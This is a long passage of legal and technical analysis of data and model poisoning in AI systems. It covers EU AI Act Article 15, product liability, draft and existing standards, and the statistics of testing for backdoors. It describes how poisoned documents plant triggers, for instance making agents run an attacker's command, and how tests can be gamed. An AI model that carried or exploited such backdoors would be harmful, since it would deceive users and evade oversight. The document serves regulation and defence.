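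These rules help most when the supplier knows about the problem. A supplier cannot disclose poisoning it has not noticed in its data or model, although access for testing would still be useful.

The duty to sign an agreement doesn't apply to people who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence, unless they are publishing a general-purpose model. A provider can therefore use a free image dataset without an agreement, but appears to need one for a free language model. It is hard to see how a provider would get one from an anonymous person who uploaded a modified model to Hugging Face. The safest conclusion is that such models don't belong in high-risk systems, although the Act doesn't expressly forbid them.

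The person who planted the backdoor may have no duties under the AI Act. Commission guidelines from 2025 treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning a backdoor into a model uses far less, perhaps an hour on one processor. Criminal law may apply to the attacker, but the Act places the burden on whoever puts the resulting system on the market.

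### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. According to the 2026 regulation, they were delayed because the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were not ready in time. The table gives the dates that matter for poisoning.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
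| New product liability rules, for products marketed after this date | 9 December 2026 |
| Article 15, for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 |
| Article 15, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Most systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company sells one unit before that date, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards. It isn't clear whether regular retraining counts as a significant change in design. If it doesn't, a recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could keep learning from new applications for years without having to meet Article 15, even though continuous learning makes it easier to poison.

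Different rules will apply to some products. AI in machinery now comes under the EU's machinery regulation, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to that regulation by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit how far Articles 9 to 15 apply where existing product law gives equal or better protection.

### The Cyber Resilience Act route

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. The 2026 regulation added a paragraph to Article 42 of the AI Act, under which high-risk systems that meet certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act "shall be deemed to comply" with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

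Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats a high-risk AI system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if three conditions are met. The product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, the manufacturer's processes must meet them too, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The Cyber Resilience Act's rule that products must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale doesn't cover a backdoor that nobody has discovered. But the third condition means that the manufacturer still has to consider attacks specific to AI. Recital 77 of the AI Act confirms this by including data poisoning among the risks that the manufacturer's assessment should cover.

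The new paragraph also restates a rule that Article 12 already contained. According to the recitals of the 2026 regulation, the aim was to make the rule more visible without altering how the two laws interact. The rule's main benefit is that a manufacturer can use one procedure for both laws.

The Cyber Resilience Act route covers only cybersecurity, so the accuracy and robustness requirements, including the rule on feedback loops, still apply separately. Some systems can't use it, because the Act excludes medical devices and cars, among other products. The law firm Hannes Snellman gives the route's start date as 11 December 2027, which is nine days after Article 15 begins to apply to recruitment tools and the other listed uses.

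### Liability when someone exploits a defect

The AI Act lets authorities fine a provider but doesn't give injured people compensation. They can claim it under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to keep learning after its release.

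Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when a third party's actions helped cause the damage. Suppose an attacker poisons a public collection of X-rays, and a diagnostic system trained on it misses tumours whenever an image contains a certain mark. A patient whose treatment comes too late can claim full compensation from the manufacturer if the system was defective. The manufacturer may then try to recover the money from the attacker, if it can identify them.

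A successful attack doesn't automatically prove a defect. When someone breaks into a product after its sale, the manufacturer can argue that the product was as secure as anyone could expect. That argument is weaker for poisoning, because the backdoor was already in the product when the manufacturer sold it. A court could decide that patients are entitled to expect a diagnostic system without hidden behaviour, however careful its maker was. The directive would then be stricter than Article 15, and a provider that had taken every appropriate measure could still have to pay damages.

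The manufacturer's best defence would be that scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may exclude this defence. It might succeed for a backdoor built on cryptography. It would probably fail if an existing scanner could have found the backdoor, even if the manufacturer had never heard of the scanner, because the test is the general state of knowledge rather than what the manufacturer knew. A manufacturer also can't escape liability by showing that the poison arrived later, in a software update under its control.

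A breach of the AI Act can make a product liability claim easier to prove. The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, but a court must presume this if the product failed to meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered. Teichmann suggests that a system might also count as defective if its provider ignored a foreseeable misuse. For diagnostic systems in medical devices, Article 15 can't support a presumption of defect before August 2028, but the rules on medical devices might already do so.

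If a component was poisoned, its maker can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. People who publish open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds their software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

The directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and damage to data that the owner doesn't use for work at all. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination. An applicant who was rejected because someone had poisoned the recruitment tool would therefore have to rely on other laws, such as national rules on negligence or equal treatment.

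## What standards and other rules ask for

Article 15 doesn't specify which checks a provider must run on training data or how much poisoning a system must withstand. In the EU, technical standards usually supply such details. For example, EU law prohibits toys for small children from having parts they could choke on, and a European standard, EN 71-1, describes a small cylinder for checking this. If a loose part fits completely inside the cylinder, the toy isn't suitable for children under three.

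### How a standard gets legal force

The Commission first asks CEN and CENELEC, two European associations of national standards bodies, for a standard that supports a particular law. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts for the AI Act. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry. Stakeholders in member countries can comment even if they don't belong to their national standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The committee considers the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a formal vote before publication.

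The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a published standard becomes "harmonised" only after the Commission has checked that it accurately reflects the Act and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a high-risk system that follows the standard meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The Commission's request to the standards bodies notes that this presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. An authority can still challenge the system, but it has to show what is wrong. A provider may also ignore the standard and prove compliance another way.

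EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to complete this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as setting requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI. It was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard concerns how an organisation works, and a well-run organisation can still train a model on poisoned data.

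### The draft on AI cybersecurity

The standard meant to support Article 15(5) is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), known as prEN 18282, went out for comment in May 2026. The German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), costs at least €149.80, but its contents list, introduction, scope and most of its definitions are free to read.

The contents list follows the order in which a provider would work. The provider first determines the system's circumstances, then identifies its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, decides which risks are relevant, selects measures, tests the system and documents the work.

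For the recruitment tool discussed earlier, the circumstances would include monthly retraining on CVs that outsiders write. One vulnerability is that the tool can learn to favour an unusual phrase merely because strong applicants used it. The threat is a group of applicants who plant such a phrase. The draft defines a cybersecurity risk as a combination of how likely an incident is and how much loss or disruption it would cause, so the provider would have to estimate both. It might then remove unusual phrases shared by many CVs before retraining the tool, test whether a planted phrase still changes the ranking, and record the result.

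The draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves passwords, servers and networks to other standards. Nolte and colleagues drew a similar line between AI-specific and ordinary vulnerabilities. The provider feeds the results into the general risk management system that Article 9 requires, as the draft doesn't set up a separate one.

### Five kinds of measure

The draft has a separate heading for each of the five verbs in Article 15(5) (prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for) under data poisoning, and again under model poisoning. A provider that filters its data carefully but has no plan for discovering poisoning later would therefore have visible gaps to explain.

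Under CEN-CENELEC's definition, detection includes noticing attempted attacks and can happen during training, deployment or operation. A developer who finds planted comments before training begins has detected an attack, even though no model was harmed. The draft uses "control" only for measures that limit or contain the consequences of an attack over time, such as stopping an agent from running downloaded scripts. Security engineers often use the word more broadly, for any safeguard.

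In ordinary security practice, responding to an attack means reacting immediately, such as by switching to an older model, while resolving it means removing the cause, for instance by retraining without the poisoned data. The distinction is useful for poisoning because the two steps can be months apart.

### Tests and acceptance criteria

Two headings in the draft, "Poisoning resistance testing" and "Acceptance criteria", could matter more than the rest. Together they suggest that a provider will have to test its system against poisoning and compare the result with some standard of success.

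The page numbers suggest that the clauses on poisoning tests and acceptance criteria contain little detail. The poisoning clause begins and ends on the same page, which also holds the start of the clause on adversarial testing. The acceptance criteria share a page with two other kinds of testing and the beginning of the rules on documentation. That leaves room for a general rule or an instruction that providers set their own limits, but hardly for a separate pass mark for each kind of attack. The adversarial testing clause has a heading for what the attacker knows, while the poisoning clause has no subheadings. A poisoning test needs assumptions about the attacker just as much, since an attacker who can add 5,000 examples poses a very different threat from one who can add 50.

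According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. Principles in the introduction make this less strict than it sounds. One is that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, so the draft does not guarantee protection against every possible attack. Another is that a provider may use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as it justifies them in its technical documentation.

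These statements are compatible. Two inspectors checking whether every file in a dataset matches its signed hash would get the same answer, but a match doesn't show that the data was clean when someone signed it. Such criteria can assess a measure objectively without showing how well the whole system resists attack.

The exception for alternative measures is sensible, because many defences against poisoning aren't mature. A company that fine-tunes someone else's language model, for example, would do better to restrict what the model can do than to pretend it had checked the pretraining data. The weakness is that, for recruitment and most of the other listed uses, the Act lets providers assess their own compliance without an outside body. The provider therefore writes the justification and is the first to approve it, and an authority may not see it until something has gone wrong.

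Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) had already warned of this difficulty in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, saying that some aspects of AI security were still research topics and might not be mature enough for exhaustive standards. They also found that existing standards seemed to lack metrics for robustness and ways to trace where data and AI components came from, and that there were too few standards on the skills and tools of the people who assess compliance. Patrick Bezombes later took part in the European work on the new draft, and a public repository of standards lists him as a convenor in the draft's entry. The exception for unattainable techniques looks like a response to the warning about immaturity. It is harder to tell whether the clauses on testing supply the missing metrics.

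### Definitions that go beyond the Act

The draft defines data poisoning as manipulation of training data, but also counts manipulation of data used "during inference" or in retrieval. Article 15(5) refers only to the training data set. Suppose the recruitment tool looks up descriptions of universities whenever it ranks a CV, and someone plants a false description. This is data poisoning under the draft's definition but not under the Act's wording. The draft isn't entirely consistent, because its scope repeats the Act's narrower phrase.

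The wider definition usefully encourages providers to check everything the system reads, but it gives one name to two problems with different remedies. A provider that reported "no data poisoning found" after checking only its document store could therefore mislead a customer who was worried about the model.

The definition of model poisoning is also broader than the Act's. It adds model parameters, model architectures and training processes, so it covers most of the attacks that the Act's wording fits poorly, such as malicious updates in federated learning. A separate definition covers model files that run malicious code when someone opens them.

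The draft treats "model flaws" as weaknesses, such as a poor design choice, that exist independently of any outside attack. Nolte and colleagues suggest that a planted backdoor could count as a model flaw, which fits badly with that reading. The disagreement matters less if the broader definition of model poisoning already covers the backdoor. Sabotage by employees is still hard to fit within the draft's definition of AI cybersecurity, which refers to "malicious third parties".

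A standard can't change the law, so if a court adopted the Act's narrower meaning of model poisoning, the draft's definition wouldn't expand a provider's legal duties. The draft's definition would still influence what providers do, since most will probably find it easier to follow the standard than to argue about its definitions.

### After the comment period

The public enquiry ran for two months and ended in mid-July 2026. No result seems to have been announced, and the public repository still listed the document as a draft in November. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, also lists it as under development, alongside the published EN 18286.

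prEN 18282 may be published without a formal vote after its enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's project entry, as Lithuania's standards body displays it, includes the vote. But CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure for AI standards under which a successful enquiry can lead straight to publication, with the committee dealing with comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, the committee would not address an objection that its acceptance criteria are too vague until the second version, but providers could rely on the first once the Commission had cited it.

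A catalogue entry lists 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date for the draft standard, prEN 18282. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would be cited in mid-April 2027 and give a presumption of compliance from then, more than seven months before Article 15 begins to apply to recruitment tools. That may be optimistic, because the draft reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, more than eight months behind schedule. If suitable standards don't arrive, the Commission can adopt its own common specifications under conditions set in the Act.

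Outsiders can't easily follow what the committee does with the comments. The European Ombudsman has been examining a complaint that the agendas and minutes of JTC 21 and its working groups aren't public. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but it took no position on drafting documents. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman asked the Commission in November 2026 to make this work more transparent. The request is well founded, because if the committee decides how much testing is enough, it is deciding a matter of public safety as well as a technical one.

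### Records and recommended practice

ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards organisation, has published a baseline standard for AI security, EN 304 223. It began as a technical specification in April 2025, closely based on a British government code of practice, and later became a European Standard. It isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption of compliance with the Act.

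The standard's most relevant provision requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it. This is based on the realistic assumption that developers will probably discover poison in public data only after training, if at all. The standard recommends recording at least the source, such as the address of a web page, and the time of collection.

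This is a documentation requirement aimed directly at poisoning. The records help only if someone reports the attack. For example, if someone reports that a web domain changed hands in March and began serving altered pictures, a developer can use the records to check whether it downloaded anything from that domain afterwards.

ETSI also requires developers to check and clean their data, to repeat this when a model learns from user feedback, and to release hashes so that others can verify model components. Developers must test systems for security before release. These requirements cover process, and ETSI doesn't set a maximum attack success rate.

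The NIST vocabulary of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, is voluntary and sets no test that a provider could pass or fail. It matches each class of attack with known defences and explains their limits, so a provider can use it as a checklist of threats to consider. For general degradation, for instance, it covers cleaning the training data and robust training methods, and for backdoors it adds trigger reconstruction and model inspection. NIST's guide to secure development of generative AI, SP 800-218A (2024), is more practical. It recommends analysing data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training, and verifying the data's integrity and, when known, its provenance. It leaves the choice of method and the acceptable result to the developer.

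Lists like these have legal value even though they aren't binding. A European court or regulator could assess the "generally acknowledged state of the art" partly by checking whether a precaution appeared in well-known guidance. Skipping a hash check, for example, is even harder to justify when several public bodies recommend it.

### Medical devices and defence suppliers in the United States

US law has no general equivalent of Article 15, but some sectors have their own rules. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers of connected medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. They must also have processes that provide a "reasonable assurance" of cybersecurity. The section applies to devices with and without AI and doesn't mention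 poisoning.

A draft FDA guidance document from January 2025 on devices with AI functions names data poisoning among the threats that manufacturers should consider, and gives medical diagnosis as an area where altered data could cause harm. Guidance of this kind isn't binding. The security evidence the FDA receives is mainly documentation, including a threat analysis and reports of tests such as attempts to break into the device. The agency also reviews measurements of a device's diagnostic accuracy, but these can miss a backdoor. The list of software components wouldn't reveal one either if the poison was in the training data.

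Defence procurement comes closer to a direct rule on poisoning. Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 instructs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and to write that framework into its contracting rules. The framework must address supply chain risks including data poisoning, insider threats and tampering, but Congress left the Pentagon to decide what suppliers have to do about each.

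The framework is meant to build on existing schemes, such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification for defence contractors. The second of the certification's three levels has 110 security requirements. A contractor that scores at least 88 of 110 points can receive a conditional status while it fixes certain remaining gaps. This pass mark is based on the safeguards in the contractor's organisation. An AI version built the same way could confirm that a supplier restricts access to its training data, but it wouldn't measure how the model changes when 250 malicious documents get into that data.

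### China's sampling thresholds

China has set the most specific numerical tests. Its binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to use data from lawful sources and to improve its quality. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document, TC260-003, that explains how to check this. A recommended national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The table gives the main tests in the 2024 document.

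| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked with keywords and classifiers | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
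| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Providers must also reject a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Unlike the American and European documents, this one requires measured results that can be marked pass or fail.

However, the tests are designed to find prohibited content, not poisoning. The document lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, infringement of others' rights and, for some services, inaccuracy. The sample sizes are reasonable for that purpose. If 4% of a dataset is unacceptable, a random sample of 4,000 items will usually give an estimate between 3.4% and 4.6%, whether the dataset has a million items or a billion.

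The same sample is almost useless for finding a small number of poisoned documents. With 250 of them among 260 million, the average number in a sample of 4,000 is

4,000 × 250 / 260,000,000 ≈ 0.004

so about 259 samples in 260 would contain none. Even if one did turn up and a reviewer recognised it, the dataset would still pass, because the threshold allows 160 unacceptable items. The automated check covers far more data and would include about 25 of the poisoned documents. But it allows 2% of 26 million items to fail, which is 520,000. The tests of the model's answers would also miss a backdoor unless one of the questions happened to contain the trigger.

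The Chinese thresholds work better for small datasets. Suppose a provider fine-tunes a model on 5,000 examples, of which 250 are poisoned with openly harmful answers. A sample of 4,000 would contain about 200 poisoned examples, more than the 160 allowed, so the dataset would fail. With 100 poisoned examples, the sample would contain about 80 and the dataset would pass, although 100 such examples were enough to plant a reliable backdoor in the chat model that Souly and colleagues tested.

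## Whether resistance to poisoning can be measured

The Chinese thresholds set numerical limits on prohibited content, while the European and American documents address poisoning without giving any. A regulator who wanted a number for poisoning might take one from the best-known experiment and write that "the system shall withstand 250 poisoned documents". No law contains such a rule, but working out how to test it is useful because any other number would raise the same difficulties.

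### What the rule would have to settle

A tester would need to know what the attacker knows, where the documents enter, what the attacker wants the model to do, what the trigger is, how to count a success, how certain the result has to be, and what result is good enough. The table shows how much the first five matter.

| Choice | One version of the rule | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | The attacker doesn't know the filter: outlier detectors stopped every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried | The attacker knows the filter: a spam filter's error rose from 3% to 24% |
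| Entry point | The attacker posts 250 web comments: about 10 reach the training data | The attacker gets all 250 documents into the training data |
| Behaviour | Writing nonsense: 250 documents worked at every model size | Running the attacker's command: 2,500 documents worked on only 1.4% of prompts |
| Trigger | An ordinary file path: 92.7% success | A rare string: 10.5% success |
| Measure of success | At least once in 32 tries: 92.7% | On a single try: 50.9% |

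The estimate for comments uses the survival rates Graf and colleagues measured. The last two rows come from the largest agents Hu and colleagues trained, with about 500,000 poisoned documents instead of 250. The 1.4% in the behaviour row comes from a single agent of the same size, with the rare string and 32 tries. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* had already warned against treating the 250-document result as proof that so few documents could plant a complicated data-stealing behaviour in a much larger model.

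Even a rule that settled all five points would leave the text of the documents open to dispute. Hu and colleagues' poison worked far better as prose than as imitation conversations. With the rare string, the imitation conversations never got above 1% at any model size or stage of training. Length may also matter, since Souly and colleagues' documents were about eight times as long as Hu and colleagues'.

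The required certainty matters because training is partly random. One of Hu and colleagues' three runs with the rare string reached 20.0% over 32 tries. The three averaged 10.5%, so the other two averaged about 6%. If the pass mark were 15%, the same developer with the same data could pass or fail depending on the random numbers used at the start of training.

The right pass mark depends on the behaviour the poison is meant to cause. Unpoisoned models never produced the attacker's command in Hu and colleagues' tests, so any success suggests poisoning. But unpoisoned models do write insecure code, so a test for that would have to compare the poisoned model with a clean one. The pass mark also depends on how much harm the behaviour could do. An agent that runs an attacker's script on one triggered request in 100 is dangerous, while a model that favours one carmaker slightly more often than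 another may never do measurable harm.

Providers could also choose a measure that makes their model look more robust. Nolte and colleagues explain that researchers often measure robustness as the gap between a model's accuracy on clean and on disturbed data, so the result can depend on which measure of accuracy they use. They compare picking a favourable measure with "fairness hacking", which means choosing whichever fairness measure gives the best result. In the study of vehicle sounds, a truthful report of overall accuracy alone would have hidden that the model mistook nearly every truck for a car.

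### What a clean test result shows

Suppose a tester gives a model n independent inputs and it fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a recruitment tool ranks 3,000 CVs without a serious fault, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one CV in 1,000. But this estimate holds only for CVs like those in the test. If the phrase that triggers a backdoor occurs in one ordinary CV in a million, there is a 99.7% chance that none of the 3,000 contains it, and a backdoored tool would then get the same clean result. The phrase may be far more common in the CVs the tool later ranks, because the attacker decides who puts it in a CV.

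Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents would have passed such a test, because they never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of terminal tasks when the trigger was absent.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts a figure on the problem for testers who can see only a model's answers. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ the share of inputs in actual use that contain it, and L the difference it makes to the failure rate. The tester has to estimate the failure rate in use after m random tests, without knowing whether the model is clean or backdoored. Whatever method the tester uses, the average error in the worse of these two cases is at least

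(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

If the trigger is a company's name, and the company's file paths put that name in every request, δ is 1. If the backdoor also works half the time (L = 0.5) and one test input in a million contains the trigger, the formula gives an error of at least 12 percentage points after 3,000 tests, which understates the problem. The clean model fails 0% of the time and the backdoored one 50%, but their test results are nearly always the same, so any single estimate must be wrong by at least 25 points for one of them.

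More tests help only if they include the trigger. Srivastava calculates that if a trigger appears in one test input in 1,000, a tester needs 2,996 inputs for a 95% chance of encountering it and 4,606 for a 99% chance. The 95% figure is consistent with the 3/n rule.

Srivastava proves that choosing each test question in light of earlier answers doesn't help testers find triggers scattered among the possible inputs as if at random. But such triggers would be as rare in use as in testing. A trigger that testers almost never meet but attackers can always produce needs a secret key, like the one in the signature-based backdoors that no efficient test can find. Kaneko's proof suggests that attackers who only supply data can't plant a backdoor that well hidden.

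Guessing at triggers is therefore a worthwhile way to test for poisoning. A tester who suspected a backdoor like Hu and colleagues' could put the names of 10,000 companies into file paths and try each name 32 times, for a total of 320,000 short runs. This is feasible, but it would find only backdoors triggered by a company name.

### Alarms from a detector

Scanners that search a model for backdoors have a different statistical problem. Imagine one that finds 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 models,

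backdoored models flagged = 0.9 × 100 = 90

clean models flagged = 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are correct, or 1.8%. Nobody knows the real share of backdoored models, which could be much higher or lower than this example assumes. In a competition where half the models had backdoors, as in the TrojAI rounds, 95% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. A regulator who relied on competition results would therefore expect far too many of the scanner's alarms to be correct.

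An alarm is still useful if someone can check it. If a scanner reconstructs a trigger, the provider can try it on the model, and a trigger that works is much better evidence than a score. A score alone is a poor reason to ban a product. If a second scanner of the same quality also raised an alarm, the chance of a real backdoor would rise from 1.8% to about 24%, provided that the two scanners made independent mistakes. Their mistakes may well not be independent, because the natural weaknesses that cause a false alarm in one scanner can also cause one in another.

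Lower false-alarm rates would help, but proving them requires testing many clean models. Microsoft's scanner had been tried on 13. Under the 3/n rule, a developer would have to run a scanner on about 3,000 clean models without a single alarm to show with 95% confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000.

Probes that watch a model in use can estimate how often people are activating a backdoor. Srivastava gives the correction for their mistakes:

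share of triggered inputs = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a probe flags 6% of inputs, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 90%, about 1.2% of inputs contain the trigger. If the false-alarm rate is actually 6%, the estimate falls to zero. The estimate therefore depends on how accurately the provider knows the probe's error rates, and measuring the detection rate requires examples of the backdoor.

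### Testing a deliberately poisoned copy

To test whether a system withstands 250 poisoned documents, a tester must add them to the training data, have the provider train a copy in the usual way, and measure how often the trigger works. Because the tester knows the trigger, they can test inputs that contain it, and the 3/n rule then applies to those inputs.

The result describes the training process, not the released model. The released model never learned from the tester's documents, so it may be clean even if the copy trained on them fails. It may also contain a real attacker's backdoor, with a different trigger, even if the copy passes. A crash test also wrecks a different car from the one the customer buys, but the two cars share a design. The released model and the copy share a training process, but they may differ in whether somebody poisoned their data, which is the customer's concern.

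The other difficulty is cost. Training results vary too much for a tester to rely on one poisoned copy of a model. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of poisoned training runs would produce a working backdoor, a tester needs about 60 such runs in a row that don't produce one. For the largest model in the 250-document experiments, this would cost about $2.5 million, at the $42,000 a run estimated earlier. For the largest commercial models, it would cost more than $2.5 billion.

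Fine-tuning, however, can be tested quickly. In Halloran and Bhatt's timed test, training and questioning a chat model took 4.7 minutes, so 60 such runs would take under five hours on one graphics processor. A provider that fine-tunes a model on job applications has no good financial reason to skip this test.

Developers could test how well a large model's pretraining resists poisoning by training smaller copies, but the results don't carry over reliably. Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked far better in larger models, so a test on the smallest would have understated the risk. Graf and colleagues' planted preference survived fine-tuning better in small models, so a test on a small copy would have overstated it. Developers could also avoid a full training run by adding the poison near the end of an existing one. This probably makes the attack look stronger than it is, since further clean training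 slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

Anyone who knows the test can prepare for it. An attacker can use a kind of poison that the testers didn't try, as Koh and colleagues did when they designed poison to stay within a filter's limits. A provider can delete documents that resemble the tester's, or train the model to ignore the tester's trigger, and pass without becoming safer. Keeping the test secret makes both kinds of preparation harder. But a provider that fails a secret test can't easily check whether the tester made a mistake, and every use of the test reveals something about it.

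### Five kinds of standard

Regulators could require resistance to poisoning in at least five ways. They could set a limit on attack success and let testers try any attack within a stated budget. They could demand a mathematical certificate, publish a fixed set of attacks that every system must resist, or plant backdoors in test models for the provider to find. Or they could require the provider to follow and document a process.

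| Standard | What a pass establishes | Cost | Ease of gaming | Weight in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome threshold | Testers found no attack that beat the limit | High, and extreme for pretraining | Fairly hard if testers choose the attacks | A failure is strong evidence, a pass much weaker |
| Certificate | No attack within the budget can change the certified answers | Many models to train and run | Hard, if the rule also requires accuracy | Strong on a narrow point |
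| Reference attacks | Known attacks failed | Low for fine-tuning, extreme for pretraining | Easy once the attacks are public | Easy to compare, soon out of date |
| Planted backdoors | The provider can find backdoors of that kind | Moderate | Easy if the provider knows what to expect | Evidence of skill, not of a clean product |
| Documented process | The provider took certain steps | Low | Easy, because the provider writes the record | Good evidence of care, little evidence of safety |

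An outcome threshold comes closest to what the public wants to know. But although one successful attack proves a system vulnerable, even many failed attacks may only mean that the testers searched badly for one that works, as happened with deep networks before MetaPoison.

A certificate avoids this problem because it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The rule would also have to demand accuracy, since a recruitment tool that ignored its training data and rejected every applicant would earn a perfect certificate. It would have to specify which data the certificate covers too, since a certificate for fine-tuning data would not cover the pretrained model. Certificates are the most valid of the five for the small models and fine-tuned systems where they are practical, but no useful certificate exists for pretraining.

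Reference attacks are the easiest standard to apply, but probably also the quickest to become outdated. Suppose the published set contains only documents with random characters after a trigger, and a provider has a language model rewrite its data before training. At the rates Graf and colleagues measured, about 3 of 250 such documents would survive the rewriting, so the provider would pass easily. But if an attacker planted 250 false claims about a company, about 163 would survive. A larger, regularly updated set would narrow the gap between test results and actual protection, and even an old set identifies providers that have taken no precautions.

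Planting backdoors for a provider to find tests people and tools that the other standards leave out. These exercises usually involve few backdoors, so they give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. A provider that finds 18 of 20 has a success rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Finding all 20 would support a claim of at least 86%. The exercise also needs to include clean models, because otherwise a provider could pass by flagging every model.

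A documented process is the only one of the five that every provider can manage now. It also covers things that no test of the model can, such as whether a developer could trace and remove the data from a compromised website. But a provider can follow every step and still release a backdoored model. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) also notes that in most cases the provider may assess its own compliance.

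How courts would use these results depends on the case. When an authority wants to fine a provider under the AI Act, the main question is whether the provider's measures were appropriate, and records of a careful process are directly relevant. If an injured patient sues over a diagnostic system, the court has to decide whether the product was defective, and showing that the manufacturer was careful doesn't settle that. An outcome threshold written into law would help the patient more, because a product that failed it could be presumed defective.

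Repeatability matters in court as well. If one laboratory's poisoned copy fails and another's passes, each side can call an expert to support the result it prefers. Levine and Feizi's certificates are easier to defend because the random numbers used in training are fixed, so anyone with the data can repeat the calculation.

### Checking Article 15 in practice

Researchers who have tried to turn Article 15 into practical checks have mostly produced process duties. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists 66 ways to verify compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It classifies 53 as controls, such as documents, procedures and safeguards, and 13 as tests. Its only entry under resistance to attacks is red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The paper classifies red teaming as a check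 on processes and the finished product, although poisoning works through the data and the model.

They applied the list to a machine-learning system, being developed with the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania, that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Testers tried synthetic attacks on it, including manipulated network messages. Nothing in the published account involves poisoned training data. This is a notable gap, because someone who added malicious traffic labelled as normal to the training recordings might teach the detector to ignore that attack. The plan does call for records of where the recordings came from and how engineers processed them, which would help an investigator later.

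*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) divides Article 15 into eight requirements and lists data poisoning and model poisoning as separate sources of risk. A provider using that list would have to consider each, but the list itself doesn't measure how well a system resists them.

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to write 488 questions for providers of recruitment tools. The questions on Article 15 cover how the provider spots patterns that suggest poisoning, how it checks ready-made components, and whether it would have the logs to investigate an incident. One is about tampering by "authorized or unauthorized personnel", which includes the insiders whom Article 15(5) fits poorly.

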